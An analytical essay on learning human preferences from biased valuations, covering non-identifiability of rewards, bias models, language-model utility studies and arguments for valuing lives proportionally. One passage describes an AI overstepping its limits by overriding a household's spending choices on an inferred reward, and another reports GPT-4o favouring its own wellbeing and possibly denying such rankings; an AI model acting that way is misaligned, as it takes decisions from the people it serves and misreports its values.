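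The argument depends somewhat on the programming language, since a contrived language could encode the correct pair as a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations, such as choosing the best action or reversing a sign, take little code. They also show that simplicity still fails to identify the correct pair when it takes a program's running time into account. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs in the list, but it would probably allow mixtures, such as one absurd pair for half of all situations and another for the rest.

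The paper doesn't prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but it gives reasons to expect this. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. The policy records the payments but not how much of each was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and some participants in a study of a puzzle about gambles changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument.

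Even if a few general principles account for most of these details, making the sensible pair simpler than it looks, its upside-down version would be about as simple.

The bird payments raise the difficulty even without absurd pairs. Any explanation of them must include a formula that turns 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds into nearly equal payments. A programmer can put the formula in the reward function or in the planner, and it's about the same length in both. Explaining other flat curves, such as people's weak response to the death tolls of wars, doesn't favor the planner either. One formula there could explain many curves at once, but so could one formula for diminishing value applied to every good in the reward function.

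### Which assumptions would help

People constantly infer what others want and what mistakes they make, and these inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and connect the need for them to Hume's view that we can't work out what ought to be from facts about what is.

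The weak assumption that people usually pursue what they want with some success rules out the reading in which they hate birds. Choosing among the capped, logarithmic and linear readings requires a stronger assumption, because all three describe people who want to save birds and do so.

We could assume that people care about outcomes and not about how a question describes them. The judgements of past wars must then contain an error, because people responded far more strongly to deaths per day than to total deaths, although the toll was the same. But the assumption doesn't tell us which set of judgements is wrong, and it's even less helpful with the bird survey, where the three groups considered different outcomes.

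We could also assume that people judge size the same way whether or not we already know what they want. Suppose an experimenter sells tickets that pay one cent per bird in a flock. A ticket for 2,000 birds pays $20 and one for 200,000 pays $2,000, so buyers would surely offer far more for the second. This would count against a planner that always compresses numbers. However, a defender of the linear reading could say that the buyers multiplied because they were buying tickets, while the survey respondents relied on their feelings about a drowning bird.

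A learner might also look at the steps someone takes to reach a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very good hand and calls Bob's bet although he seems confident. She may want to win money and think her cards are good enough. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his manner that he will. Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart if we could see whether her decision procedure uses the cards or Bob's behaviour. This works only if we know what each part of the procedure represents, which is hard to establish in a human brain. In the bird example, we would want to know whether a respondent represents the number of birds saved but gives it little weight, or never represents it at all.

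People's preferences about which of their own choices should count are another possible source of assumptions.

A mistaken assumption can also lead an AI to take decisions away from people. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a learner that attributes mistakes to someone can expect that taking over her choices would get her more of what it thinks she wants. On the linear reading, a household that refuses to pay $100 to save 200,000 birds gives up $7,900 of value. An AI that accepted this reading and managed the household's bank account would have a strong reason to pay anyway.

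### Modelling a known bias

Researchers who already know about a bias can write it into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this with false beliefs and with temptation. It models temptation by having people divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which feels like only $55. But $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days, so a person who prefers the $110 a month ahead will switch to the $100 as the day approaches.

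In one of their examples, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. The learner infers that she is either behaving very erratically or giving in to a temptation she didn't foresee. If she is giving in to temptation, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have headed for it, but not by enough to make her walk past the shop. A woman who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid it.

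In another example, someone chooses the donut shop in two episodes out of three. The learner still assigns a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café, while a learner without temptation in its model concludes that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier visits to the café and asked them to explain the two routes. The participants also gave the highest ratings to explanations involving temptation.

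The method succeeds because behaviour can show temptation. Someone who wanted donuts all along would have little reason to walk towards the café. But a respondent who loses track of large numbers writes only $88, and nothing in that answer shows whether they would have written $8,000 without the bias.

We can add compression to the model in the same way. Suppose a respondent perceives n birds as a number proportional to n^b, and values them in proportion to that perceived number raised to the power a. Her payments then grow as n^(ab), and the survey measures only the product ab, which is about 0.02. Suppose 2,000 birds are worth $80 to her. If all the flattening is in her values (b = 1), a billion birds are worth $105. If it is divided equally between values and judgement, so that a and b are both about 0.14, they are worth about $530. If it is all in her judgement (a = 1), they are worth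 $40 million. Larger surveys of the same kind would measure the product more accurately, but would give the learner no evidence about how to divide it between a and b.

Evans and colleagues could check their model against human judges because people are good at explaining one another's choices in simple, familiar situations. Rescuing a billion birds is neither simple nor familiar, and judges might well disagree about what it means when someone would pay the same amount however many birds are saved.

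### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody can list every bias in advance, a learner might try to discover them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people who moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some gave in to temptation, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed. A neural network served as the model of their planning, and it learned their biases from 8,000 demonstrations.

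Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the researchers had to add assumptions, the first being that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. In one version, the learner was also given the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks and used them to learn the planner. In the other, it was given no rewards, and the researchers assumed instead that people were close to optimal. The network in that version first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

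The researchers scored each method by how much of the available reward an AI would collect by pursuing the rewards the method inferred. Averaged over all the simulated people, the version with known rewards scored 90% and the version that assumed near-optimality about 86%. A learner that treated everyone as a Boltzmann chooser scored 80%, and one that treated everyone as optimal scored 67%. With neither known rewards nor the starting assumption of optimality, the score fell to about zero.

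Learning the biases was therefore better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network also introduced error. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%. Shah and colleagues judge that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, and suggest combining data with what psychologists already know.

Their results also suggest that predictive accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, one of the versions without the optimal start predicted an optimal person's moves best, at 72%, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The successful learned versions predicted 62% to 64% of the moves, and the exact planner, which inferred the best rewards, predicted only 26%. Prediction is an imperfect measure here because several moves are often equally good.

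For the bird payments, a learner that starts by assuming people are close to optimal will favour the flat readings even if the linear one is true, because refusing to pay $100 for the largest rescue is a large mistake on the linear reading and no mistake on the flat ones. The other approach requires cases in which we already know how much people value large numbers of lives, which is what we were hoping to find out. We could use games with cash prizes instead, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

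### When the correction is slightly wrong

Engineers who correct for compression also have to get its strength right. Suppose they choose a value for b, the exponent that describes how people judge size, and work out a from the survey. If b is 0.02, a billion birds are worth about $63 million. If b is 0.03, they are worth about $680,000. The correction divides by b, which is so small that a difference of 0.01 changes the answer by a factor of about 90.

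Skalse and Abate found similar fragility in other parts of the planner. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank every policy in the same order and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated. If the learner assumes the wrong discount rate, which is how much less people value later rewards, the inferred reward function can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, however small the error. The same is true if the learner is slightly wrong about which outcomes follow from which actions.

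For example, suppose the learner believes that a woman discounts the future by 9% a year, when she really discounts it by 10%. At 9%, receiving $1 million now and repaying $1.09 million next year is neither good nor bad. The learner can therefore add such a loan, of any size, to the reward function it attributes to her without changing its predictions. At her true rate of 10%, the loan is worth taking, and an AI that acted on the inferred reward function might ignore everything else she wants in order to arrange more of these loans.

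If people are Boltzmann choosers and the learner knows their whole policy, a wrong value of β only multiplies every reward by the same factor, which leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Compression is more harmful because it changes the ratio between the reward for a large rescue and the reward for a small one.

These theorems concern the worst case, which may be rare. The proofs rely on strange reward functions like the one with the giant loan, and Skalse and Abate suggest that engineers might avoid some of the trouble by limiting which reward functions the learner considers. But the true one has to remain among them. For the birds, allowing only linear functions would remove the ambiguity between the three readings, but only by assuming which one is correct.

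### People who are still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that when people become better at choosing with experience, this can make it harder to learn how strong their preferences are. If a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, an observer can recover what she likes best from her behaviour, but there is no general way to recover how much better it is than the alternatives.

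The proof uses a person who always picks the same option. She may value it far more than the others or be indifferent between all of them, and her choice is optimal either way. Similarly, someone who always chooses the larger of two rescues has shown only that saving more birds is better, which is true on all three readings.

Random mistakes can reveal more if the learner knows how they arise. If the person is a Boltzmann chooser, the learner can infer how much more she values the larger rescue from how often she picks it. But if her sense of large numbers is still compressed, the learner will mistake the gap between the compressed values for the gap between her real values.

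### Changing how people answer

Researchers can also keep the preference model unchanged and teach people to answer according to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a vehicle travels across a grid. Players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin, and gain 50 for reaching the goal. They saw pairs of short routes and said which they preferred. Under one model, people prefer the route that earned more points. Under another, they prefer the route that came closer to the best possible play. That route may have earned little so far but left the vehicle near the goal.

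Players' answers fitted a model better when the screen displayed the number used in that model, or when players were trained to calculate the number themselves. In another experiment, players trained on the delivery game and then judged routes in a new spaceship game. Training on points still influenced their answers, but training on the quality of play did not. The researchers suspect that calculating the quality of play, which was harder, exhausted people, and they note that answers already fitted the quality-of-play model fairly well without training.

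Answers that matched a preference model more closely didn't always produce better reward functions. Players trained to count points gave answers that fitted the points model more closely, but the rewards a learner inferred from those answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves, and they don't address risk aversion or other assumptions about irrationality.

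A survey about birds could use the same methods, showing the cost per bird beside each total or training respondents to decide what one bird is worth and multiply. Their answers would probably become much more proportional to the number of birds, and a learner's linear model would fit them well. In the delivery game, the researchers could check whether the training had helped because they had taught the players what everything was worth. Nobody knows beforehand what 200,000 birds are worth to a respondent, so the learner could not infer whether the training had helped her express a preference or given her a new one.

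## What language models have absorbed from human valuations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, already learn from human valuations. Developers first train them to predict human writing, which is full of remarks about how much things matter, and then usually adjust them using people's comparisons of their answers. The first step has no model of human error, and the second typically relies on the Boltzmann model, which doesn't account for scope insensitivity. If people write about 200,000 deaths as though they were only slightly worse than 2,000, a language model could learn the same insensitivity without anyone intending it.

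Researchers can question a model far more often than they can question any person. But they still have to infer its values from its answers, and as with a person, those answers could reflect either values or errors.

### From forced choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order.

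They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which describes how much its utility varies from one choice to the next. The predicted chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

where Φ turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. This is a Thurstonian model, a close relative of the Boltzmann model. A computer adjusts the averages and spreads until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible. It treats "100 lives" and "200 lives" as unrelated labels, so at this stage nobody has assumed any curve.

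The utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly predicted 92% of the choices set aside for testing. Those fitted to a simulated model that answered at random predicted 50.3%. The fit was generally better for more capable models, and GPT-4o's utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, relabelled the options or placed them in long software logs.

The method needs an assumption about mistakes. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference and average over the two orders, which gives a 50% preference for each option. They have some evidence for this interpretation. Averaging makes the utilities predict other choices better, and GPT-4o consistently chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. But a habit of answering "A" could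 also hide a weak preference, in which case the method would make two similar outcomes look closer in value than they are.

### Exchange rates between lives

The researchers assumed a curve when they compared different goods, such as lives in Japan and lives in the United States. For each good they fitted

U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

where N is the quantity and a and b are constants for that good. The curves let them work out how many units of one good have the same utility as a given amount of another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives one atheist life. The model also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If someone asks such a model directly, it may deny ranking some people's lives above others'.

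These exchange rates imply that one Japanese life has the same utility as ten American lives, but not that it has ten times the utility of one American life. If the logarithm's coefficient a is the same for both countries, we can replace every utility U with e^(U/a). This keeps all the outcomes in the same order and the exchange rate at ten to one, but makes utility proportional to the number of lives instead of logarithmic. The rates are therefore evidence about whose lives a model favours, but not about whether it values a thousand lives in proportion to their number.

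### How much of the curve is found

The logarithm is only partly an assumption. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a separate utility for each quantity, so the points could have fallen on a straight line, which a logarithm would have fitted badly. They report that the logarithm often fits very well. Their example plots GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of healthy life, from roughly a tenth of a year to ten years, for 13 recipients including Joe Biden, Beyoncé and an AI agent. They left a good out of the exchange rates if the fit's average squared error was above 0.05, which would have excluded goods with a very different curve.

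That test would accept some curves that differ greatly from a logarithm at larger quantities. Suppose a model's true utilities over this range follow N^0.3 and rise by 4 units, about the full height of the plot. The best-fitting logarithm would have an average squared error of about 0.04, so the good would pass the test. Going from ten healthy years to a billion would then add about 16 units on the fitted logarithm, but more than 1,300 on the true curve.

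A more basic problem is that the distances between utilities come from how often a model changes its answer. Suppose a model values lives in exact proportion to their number but misjudges each total by a random percentage, typically about 30%, and picks whichever total seems larger. Taking logarithms keeps the totals in the same order and turns the percentage errors into errors of a fixed typical size, which is what the Thurstonian formula describes. This model would choose 20 lives over 10 about 95% of the time, and 2 million over 1 million just as often. Its fitted utilities would therefore be logarithmic in the number of lives, even though its values were linear.

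This is the same ambiguity as in the bird survey, where the answers could reflect what people value or how they judge size. Choices between gambles could help resolve it. The imaginary model might rate an uncertain rescue by its average result, while a model with a truly concave utility function would be risk-averse in the number of lives saved.

The researchers tested gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and found that the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes in more capable models. This is some reason to treat the curves as attitudes to risk. But the reported result is an average over many kinds of outcomes, so we can't conclude that it holds for numbers of lives. Even if it does, their formula can't assign a sensible value to a rescue that might save nobody, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

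Mazeika and colleagues report no fitted utility curve for sums of money, but one of their experiments effectively assumes that utility is proportional to the amount. They offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum later, and used the sum that made a model indifferent to measure how much it discounts the future. If a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $4,000 in a year, this method implies that it values money in a year at a quarter of money now. But if its utility is the square root of the amount, $4,000 is only twice as good as $1,000, and the true figure is a half.

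### Ratings of small wins and losses

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) told each of ten models that it had a 50% chance of winning some amount between £0.20 and £12, and asked it to rate how a win would feel from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). They did the same for losses. Nine of the models had gone through the usual training after learning to predict text, and each of these did the task 30 times.

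When the nine models rated each amount of money in a separate conversation, their ratings were very flat. The researchers fitted the ratings with curves of the form β · x^ρ, where x is the amount and a ρ of 1 would mean proportional ratings. All the values of ρ were between 0.01 and 0.37. The same models chose between a coin toss and a sure amount, and the last two columns of the table show how often they took the toss.

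| Model | ρ for wins | ρ for losses | Took the toss when its average was higher | Took the toss when its average was lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 84% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 97% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97% | 9% |
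| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 32% | 23% |

A £12 win is 60 times as large as a £0.20 win. GPT-5.2's exponent for wins implies a rating about 3.4 times as high for the larger win, while GPT-4o mini's implies one only about 1.1 times as high. A standard human exponent is 0.88, but it was estimated from choices rather than ratings of feelings.

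The rating scale's upper limit of 50 could produce some of this flatness. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of up to £2 an average rating of about 38, which left little room to rate larger wins higher. Marks and Vollberg didn't repeat the task with a wider scale. But the limit can't explain all of the flatness, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted ratings for wins rise only from about 24 to about 27, well short of 50.

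It probably matters more that a model rating one amount has no indication that £12 is the most it will be given. To test this, the researchers showed GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 their own earlier ratings, and the exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When the models rated all the amounts in one list, the exponents were between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were nearly linear. In a second task, about share prices, the exponents also rose, from 0.26–0.43 for separate ratings to 0.98–0.99 for the list.

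This resembles the way people respond more strongly to size in joint evaluation, but it is doubtful evidence that the models valued money linearly all along. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano rated each amount at face value, giving 12 to a win of £12 and −12 to a loss of £12. Copying the number is an easy way to fill in a long list, and it makes the ratings linear even if the model makes no judgment about how much better a larger win would feel.

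The models also weighed gains and losses differently from people. People are usually loss-averse when they choose, but in ratings like these they treat gains and losses about equally. Eight of the nine models rated a £1 win as more intense than a £1 loss, and the ninth did so for amounts above about £2. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have picked this up from human language, in which positive words are more common than negative ones. If so, a model trained on human writing learns partly how people feel and partly how they talk, which can differ.

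### What the choices add

GPT-5 nano took almost every gamble with a higher average payout than the sure amount. It would have been much more cautious if it had used its separate ratings to choose. With their exponent of 0.16, a coin toss for £12 or nothing is worth only as much as a sure 16 pence. Four other models took such higher-average gambles at least 94% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed the averages more loosely. GPT-4o mini often took gambles it should have refused, and Llama 4 Maverick refused most gambles whatever the odds.

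Most of the models showed a little caution. When the toss and the sure amount had the same average, eight of the nine took the toss only 11% to 38% of the time.

The researchers also fitted exponents of 0.22 to 0.97 to some of the choices. These values aren't good evidence of strong curvature, because the choices were whether to accept a toss that would win one amount or lose another. Someone who gives gains and losses equal weight should accept such a toss whenever the gain is larger than the loss, and the exponent affects only how consistently they do so. At GPT-5 nano's fitted exponent of 0.51, the toss for £12 or nothing would be worth about £3.10, which is again a far more cautious valuation than its actual choices showed.

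We can't infer much about preferences over large sums from choices about such small ones. A person with £10,000 whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would value the toss for £12 at less than a penny below its £6 average. She would therefore choose the option with the higher average payoff in nearly all of these choices, yet she would refuse to stake most of her savings on a slightly favourable bet. Rabin's argument implies that anyone who is reasonably cautious about large sums should be almost indifferent to risk over small ones. The models' choices are therefore compatible with a linear, logarithmic or bounded utility for money.

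How a model evaluates small bets is weak evidence of how it values lives. A model could multiply probabilities by pounds because textbooks treat that as the right way to evaluate a small bet, and still respond to disasters as newspapers do, without scaling its concern to the number of deaths.

### Whether feedback training changes the curve

Marks and Vollberg included a *base model*, Llama 3.1 405B, which is trained only to predict text. Its ratings were also very flat, with an exponent of about 0.07. So feedback from human raters isn't needed to produce the flatness, which could come from human writing alone.

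The researchers treat this result as preliminary. They had tested the base model months earlier with slightly different questions, and its provider withdrew it before they could test it again. They also didn't compare it with a feedback-trained version of the same model, so the result doesn't show whether such training usually makes the curve flatter or straighter. A better test would ask one model the same questions before and after the training, and would use gambles over large numbers of lives as well as ratings.

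Further training can change a model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. If the assembly had been insensitive to the number of lives at stake, the model would presumably have learned that too. But the experiment didn't measure how training changed the model's response to numbers, and a language model played the citizens, so it doesn't show how real people's feedback affects a model. Developers could also deliberately train a particular attitude to risk, whatever the human data contain.

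### Copying people's answers

Models can give human-like answers for reasons that differ from people's. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products, with some purchases described as treats or upgrades and others as routine. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the description suggested a pleasure, much as people would be.

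According to the theory of human choice the researchers tested, such descriptions should make a buyer care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and description showed both changes. Neither more reasoning before the answer nor a larger model reliably made the choices more human-like. An engineer who used the psychology of human error to correct a model's answers might therefore be correcting for a process the model doesn't have.

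We also can't count each model as independent evidence of what people value. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and they suspect that this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Ten models could agree almost perfectly because they all learned a common human error from that text, or because they all learned a preference that people would defend. The more linear ratings that models give to a list are ambiguous in the same way, since people also write differently about one disaster than about several side by side.

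If developers used a language model in place of human judges, the format of the question could reverse an AI's decision. Suppose an AI facing the earlier choice between saving 2,000 birds for certain and a 5% chance of saving 200,000 asks GPT-5 nano to rate the two rescues. We don't know how the model would rate birds, but suppose its ratings rose with the number of birds as they did with the size of a cash win. If the model rated each rescue separately, the larger one would score about 2.1 times as high as the smaller. A 5% chance of it would then be worth about a tenth of the sure rescue, so the AI would choose the sure rescue. If the model rated both in a list, the larger one would score about 91 times as high, and the AI would choose the gamble, which would be worth more than four times the sure rescue.

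## The argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number

An argument might settle whether saving 200,000 lives is worth a hundred times as much as saving 2,000, which human surveys and language models' ratings do not. If there are good reasons to value lives in proportion to their number, a preference learner has grounds for treating answers that barely change with the number of lives as errors, and for correcting them to be roughly proportional.

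Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and AI, made the best-known popular case in essays such as "One Life Against the World" (2007) and "Circular Altruism" (2008). Both appear on the reading list of LessWrong's *Shut Up and Multiply*, a page named after his slogan. The argument has roughly three premises:

- Survival is worth as much to a person whether or not others survive too.
- The value of an outcome is the sum of the benefits to everyone in it.
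- Someone who cares about other people should value outcomes in that way.

If all three are true, saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100, provided they all benefit equally. A caring person whose valuations level off as the number of lives grows is then making a mistake, and a machine that learns from her should correct it. This last step also assumes that she meant her answers to express her concern for others. Someone who wrote "$25" because it seemed a decent donation wasn't estimating what the ducks were worth, so her answer doesn't show that she misjudged their value.

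In one of Yudkowsky's examples, two deaf children are asleep on a railway line as a train approaches. A man drags one of them clear and then stops for a drink, reasoning that he has already done something of unimaginable value and has no further reason to act. In another, a philanthropist spends $10 million on a disease that affects 100 people, when the same money had the same chance of curing one that will kill 10,000. Yudkowsky thinks the philanthropist is no better than the man who left the second child on the line.

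Most people would agree that one should go back for the second child, but the example shows only that saving two children is better than saving one. A person whose concern grows with the logarithm of the number saved would go back too.

### What survival is worth to each person

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, defends the first premise by arguing that the value of three lives is one plus one plus one, however many other people are doing well or badly elsewhere. He discusses an Israeli experiment in which people gave far more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight that included that child, although the treatment cost the same in both cases. If this showed that one child's good fortune is worth less when others share it, the billions of other children in the world should reduce its value too, which hardly anyone believes.

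Yudkowsky limits the premise to separate, non-interacting harms to different people. This excludes cases like a flood that kills a man's family and neighbours, where he may get much less out of survival than he would have if they had lived. In such cases, saving more people makes each survival worth more, so the total value grows faster than the number saved. A shortage of food or doctors after the rescue could have the opposite effect, but an AI could account for the shortage separately.

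### Splitting one rescue into many

Suppose someone values a rescue at the square root of the number of people it saves. One rescue of 100 people is then worth 10 to her, while 100 rescues of one person each are worth 100. She would rather send boats to 11 lone swimmers than to a sinking ferry with 100 passengers. Nothing about the passengers justifies this preference, because each of them loses as much by drowning as each swimmer does.

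In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, a donor can spend $20 on each of five efforts that save 5,000 people apiece, or $100 on one effort that saves 50,000. If she thinks saving 50,000 people is worth about the same as saving 5,000, she will choose the five smaller efforts and save 25,000 fewer people.

She could avoid the inconsistency by applying the square root to the total number of people she saves in her life, rather than to each rescue separately. It would then no longer matter how those people were grouped into rescues. But the hundredth person she saved would count for about a twentieth as much as the first, so an experienced lifeguard would have less reason than a beginner to rescue the same child.

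She could instead apply the curve to the number of people alive. The lifeguard and the beginner would then agree, and so would a donor who splits her money and one who doesn't. The splitting argument works well against a curve that restarts with each rescue, like the ones that fit the bird payments. It doesn't exclude a curve that flattens over the whole population, but, as with the flock of waterfowl, that curve is nearly straight for any rescue that saves fewer people than a world war kills.

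### Whether losses to different people add up

The philosopher John Taurek rejected the second premise. In his *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), a rescuer has a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin. *A New Taurek Problem* explains that he would do so even with 500 people on the other side, because he thinks there is no impersonal point of view from which their deaths are worse than David's, and because tossing a coin shows each person equal respect.

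Taurek finds it natural to compare what one person would suffer with what another would, and unnatural to add up the pains of a group. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) describes this method, *pairwise comparison*, as choosing so that the loss to any one individual is as small as possible. None of the five would lose more than David, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer them.

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answers Taurek's arguments one by one, including his doubt that a sum of several people's pain means anything. C. S. Lewis had similarly argued that if two people in a room each have a toothache, nobody is suffering twice as much. Parfit replies that we already understand such sums within one life. A woman may judge that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine, although she never feels all fifty at once. If fifty people have one headache each, there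 is about as much suffering, and the word "sum" has the same meaning. If pains had to belong to a single person to be added, we might as well require that they occur at a single moment, and then we could make an agony trivial by keeping it short.

Taurek also argues that David may save himself and that what is permissible for David must be permissible for us. Parfit agrees that David may save himself but thinks this permission applies only to David, because people may give some priority to their own survival. A rescuer who is a stranger to all six has no such reason to prefer David. An AI that allocates a city's ambulances is in the rescuer's position, though an AI that works only for David might claim to be in David's.

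Some people refuse to add up harms because of examples in which the harms are very unequal. In "Circular Altruism", Yudkowsky argues that one person should suffer 50 years of torture if this would prevent a googolplex of people (1 followed by a googol of zeros, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰) from each getting a speck of dust in the eye. He reaches this conclusion in small steps. Torturing a googol of people for one second less than 50 years each would be worse than torturing one person for the full 50 years. Making a googol times as many people suffer slightly less would be worse again, and so on down to dust specks. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends a similar conclusion in "Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture", and a commenter on the essay objects that specks in different eyes do not combine into one great pain.

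The argument about lives doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because everyone in a rescue stands to lose roughly the same thing. Parfit thinks someone could consistently prevent one person's agony rather than any number of much smaller pains, and still save a million people from a given harm rather than one person from the same harm. He also suspects that concern for the worst off explains some of the reluctance to add up harms across people. Few people would save one person with arthritis from blindness if they could instead save any number of blind people from arthritis, although blindness is the greater harm.

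Even if correct, Taurek's view wouldn't justify the flat payments. If a rescuer can save either one swimmer or that same swimmer and four others, nobody is worse off when all five are saved, so pairwise comparison clearly favours saving them all. Taurek's argument for tossing a coin applies when people's survival conflicts, and it gives no reason to care less about each life when there are more of them.

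### From more to proportionally more

Parfit concludes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." But saving more people could be better without its value being proportional to their number. In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor accepts that numbers matter but denies that they must always decide whom we save. The premise that values add up requires saving five people to be exactly five times as valuable as saving one, which is easiest to understand through gambles.

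In another of Yudkowsky's examples, 500 people are in danger. One plan saves 400 of them for certain, and another has a 90% chance of saving everyone and a 10% chance of saving nobody. He reports that most people choose the first plan. But when someone describes the same plans as 100 certain deaths and a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most people choose the second, so the majority must be wrong in one of the two cases.

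This inconsistency doesn't show which choice is correct. Yudkowsky favours the gamble because it saves 450 people on average, and he assumes that additional lives don't diminish in value. Someone who valued saving n lives at n^0.4 would put the sure plan at 10.99 and the gamble at 10.81, and would choose the sure plan under either description. "Shut up and multiply" conflates multiplying utilities by probabilities with multiplying the utility of one life by the number of lives. LessWrong defines it as accepting a correct expected utility calculation even when the answer feels wrong, which requires only the first kind of multiplication.

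A better argument for proportional value starts from what the people in danger would want. Suppose nobody knows which 100 would die under the sure plan, so each person has a 20% chance of dying. Under the gamble, each person's chance is 10%. If they care only about surviving, all 500 prefer the gamble. A rescuer who insists on the sure plan then doubles everyone's risk of death to satisfy her own attitude to the total number saved.

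The same reasoning fixes the shape of the curve. If the rescuer saves k of the 500 at random, each person's chance of survival is k/500, which is also what each would get from a k/500 chance of saving everyone. If she respects their indifference between these two plans, then

u(k) = (k/500) · u(500)

where u(k) is the value of saving k people and u(0) is 0. This is a straight line. The economist John Harsanyi proved a more general theorem of this kind, in which the value of an outcome to society is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals. Holden Karnofsky refers readers to it in *Defending One-Dimensional Ethics*, where he argues that an ethics based as far as possible on other people's needs and wants leads to a sum of benefits. He recommends this approach only for certain kinds of decisions.

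The argument is less persuasive when people know whether the sure plan would save them. The 400 who know it would save them will object to the gamble, and the rescuer can no longer appeal to a preference that everyone shares. She could say that everyone would have agreed to the gamble before they knew, but the 400 may not think a hypothetical agreement binds them.

*On expected utility, part 2* argues toward proportional value through a chain of trades. Its author would give up a certain rescue of one person for a 50% chance of saving five, and a certain rescue of five for a 50% chance of saving 15. It seems to follow that a 25% chance of saving 15 people is better than saving one for certain, since a rescuer who won the first gamble could then take the second. But someone can accept these trades without valuing lives in proportion to their number. If the value of saving n people grows as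 n^p, the first trade is worth making when p is above 0.43 and the second when p is above 0.63. The trades rule out curves as flat as those that fit the bird payments, whose p was about 0.02, but they don't rule out a moderate curve.

### Catastrophes and fairness

Some people think that one accident that kills 500 is worse than five accidents that kill 100 each. The larger accident could wipe out a town, leaving nobody to look after the orphans or remember the dead. Defenders of adding up benefits can count these as further harms, because they affect additional people or make life worse for the survivors. If the 500 were the last people alive, a 10% chance of losing them all would put every later generation at risk, so saving 400 for certain might well be the better choice.

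People may still dislike catastrophes for their own sake after all these harms have been counted. The argument from individual chances is a reason not to act on this dislike, since doing so would raise the risk of death for the people in danger. But that reason may not be decisive. A society might accept slightly more expected deaths to avoid having them all happen at once, and a learner that assumed lives must be valued in proportion to their number would override that choice.

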